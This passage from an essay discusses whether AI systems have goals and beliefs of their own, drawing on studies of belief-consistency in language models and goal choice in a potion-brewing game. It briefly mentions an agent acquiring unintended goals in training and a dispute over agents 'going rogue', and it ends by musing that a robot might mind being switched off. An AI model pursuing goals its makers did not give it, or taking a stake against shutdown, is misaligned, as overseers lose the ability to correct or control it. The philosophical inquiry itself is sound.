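None of the five dimensions measures whose purposes a system serves, so the survival robot could score highly on all of them and still be working for the sleeper. Autonomy comes closest, because Dung says a highly autonomous system can develop goals its designer did not intentionally give it. The CoinRun agent did this in training. Dung would count that towards its autonomy, but Shea would not count the new goal as the agent's own purpose. They could still agree about everything the agent does, because they are classifying different things.

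Other researchers also treat agency as a matter of degree. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, write that AI developers increasingly rely on systems with some capacity to act on the world and to act on or with other agents. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* places simple physical systems, organisms and AI on one continuum, and proposes interventions to test whether a system stores a goal or only appears to have one.

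### Do language models have beliefs?

Researchers can already test the weaker claims without settling whether a machine's purposes are its own. Taking the intentional stance means treating a system as having beliefs as well as goals. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether crediting language models with beliefs helps to predict their behaviour.

They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding which patients to test for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked each model 16 questions about every case, some about how probable something was and others calling for a decision. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict others.

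Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. One version told the model that missing a sick patient was *r* times as bad as testing a healthy one. Another offered a bet that won *r* points if the patient was sick and lost one point otherwise. In both, a model that wants the best average result should act whenever its belief is above this threshold:

Threshold = 1/(*r* + 1)

Suppose a model has a 25% degree of belief that a patient is sick. If *r* is 2, the threshold is 33%. The bet would lose a quarter of a point on average (0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1), so the model should refuse it. If *r* is 4, the threshold is 20% and the bet would gain a quarter of a point on average, so the model should accept. If a model makes one choice when the question is about patients and the opposite choice when it is about points, it is hard to describe the model as acting on one belief.

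Real models don't switch from never acting to always acting exactly at the threshold. Smolin and Wilder allowed for this with a formula that, in a simplified form, is:

Odds of acting = (odds of the event ÷ odds at the threshold)ᵇ

The higher *b* is, the more closely the decisions follow the belief. With a threshold of 20%, two invented values of *b* give these chances of acting:

| Degree of belief | Chance of acting if *b* = 0.5 | Chance of acting if *b* = 4 |
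|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 4% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 99.6% |

The weaker models behaved more like the middle column and the strongest more like the last one. For highly capable models, the inferred belief ordered pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also predicted their decisions well in areas or wordings that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. Weaker models were harder to predict and more affected by the wording. When the decision was presented as a bet, they often needed a higher degree of belief before acting.

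Asking one of the best models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive benefit of all its other answers combined. Models did much worse when Blandfort and Pawar asked them to predict their own behaviour. Apparently, a model can report its judgements about a patient's kidneys more reliably than it can predict its response to a user who contradicts it.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models have beliefs, as Searle surely would. The experiment also provides less evidence about goals than about beliefs, because the instructions supplied the costs and payoffs. It shows that strong models can apply a goal consistently when someone gives them one, but not what they would pursue otherwise.

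In another part of the experiment, the researchers had two models reason about the same case several times, giving a probability each time. About half the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. Two conversations with the same model can therefore involve different beliefs. If goals vary in the same way, a goal might belong to a single conversation rather than to the model as a whole.

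### Letting models choose their goals

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares how language models and 175 people choose goals. The task was a game about brewing six potions, each with a secret recipe of two or four ingredients. On each turn, the player chose a potion, tried a sequence of ingredients and found out whether it worked. After some practice and 144 free turns, players took a surprise test on all the potions. The people received no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes.

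On average, people got the recipe right on 40% of free turns and 64% of test questions. They tended to explore, learn one potion after another and then go back over what they had learned. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the free turns but much worse on the test, because they had often kept making a potion they already knew. Most of the five models preferred to repeat the same potion, and three chose easy ones more often than people did. Several tended to choose whichever potion came first in the list. Runs of the same model also resembled each other much more than different people did.

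Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception. It learned nearly all the recipes and was close to people on several measures. Telling models to answer like the student participants made little difference. Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words also made little difference, except that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had done badly with the potions, did much better with the moves.

A preference for the first item on a list is poor evidence that a machine has a purpose of its own. But making the same potion repeatedly is sensible if the aim is to succeed on every turn, and nobody had mentioned a test. A machine that chooses differently from people could still have goals, including ones unrelated to potions. The people's choices were also partly constrained, because the experimenters had written the options.

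The more interesting difference is that people spent effort learning recipes that brought them no reward. Some philosophers would see such curiosity as a sign that people's goals are their own. They would then have to say whether the same is true of Gemini, which also explored.

### What depends on the answer

Someone who has to predict or restrain an AI agent needs only the weaker senses of "goal". They need to know which outcomes the agent reliably brings about, and whether something inside it steers it towards them. In the dispute over whether OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, the two sides could have agreed on both points but not on whether the agents' purposes were their own, and Hugging Face needed the same defences either way.

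Legal responsibility doesn't require the strongest sense either, as the example of the dog and the sheep suggested. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that the law use its existing rules to attribute an AI agent's conduct to identifiable people or companies. They distinguish whether a court should treat the conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose from whether the agent has any legal status.

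Samuel deserves credit for his program's victories, although he did not choose its final weights, because he built in the goal it was pursuing. People regard a mathematician's wish to prove theorems as her own, so they do not usually credit her parents with her theorems, even if her parents taught her to love mathematics. If a machine came to have purposes of its own, its makers could likewise claim less credit for what it chose to discover.

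The strongest sense matters most for how people should treat machines. Nobody wrongs a thermostat by turning it off before the room is warm. Dung suggests, more tentatively than he argues for his five dimensions, that agency may help give a being moral status. Many people would say the being also has to be conscious, but Dung deliberately leaves consciousness out of his definition of agency.

The sleeper who wakes in 2401 will no longer need the robot. If the robot has only ever served the sleeper's purpose, that purpose is complete, and switching the robot off frustrates no goal. But if it has spent the past century on a project of its own, the sleeper has a reason to ask it before switching it off, and a stronger reason if the robot can mind being switched off.
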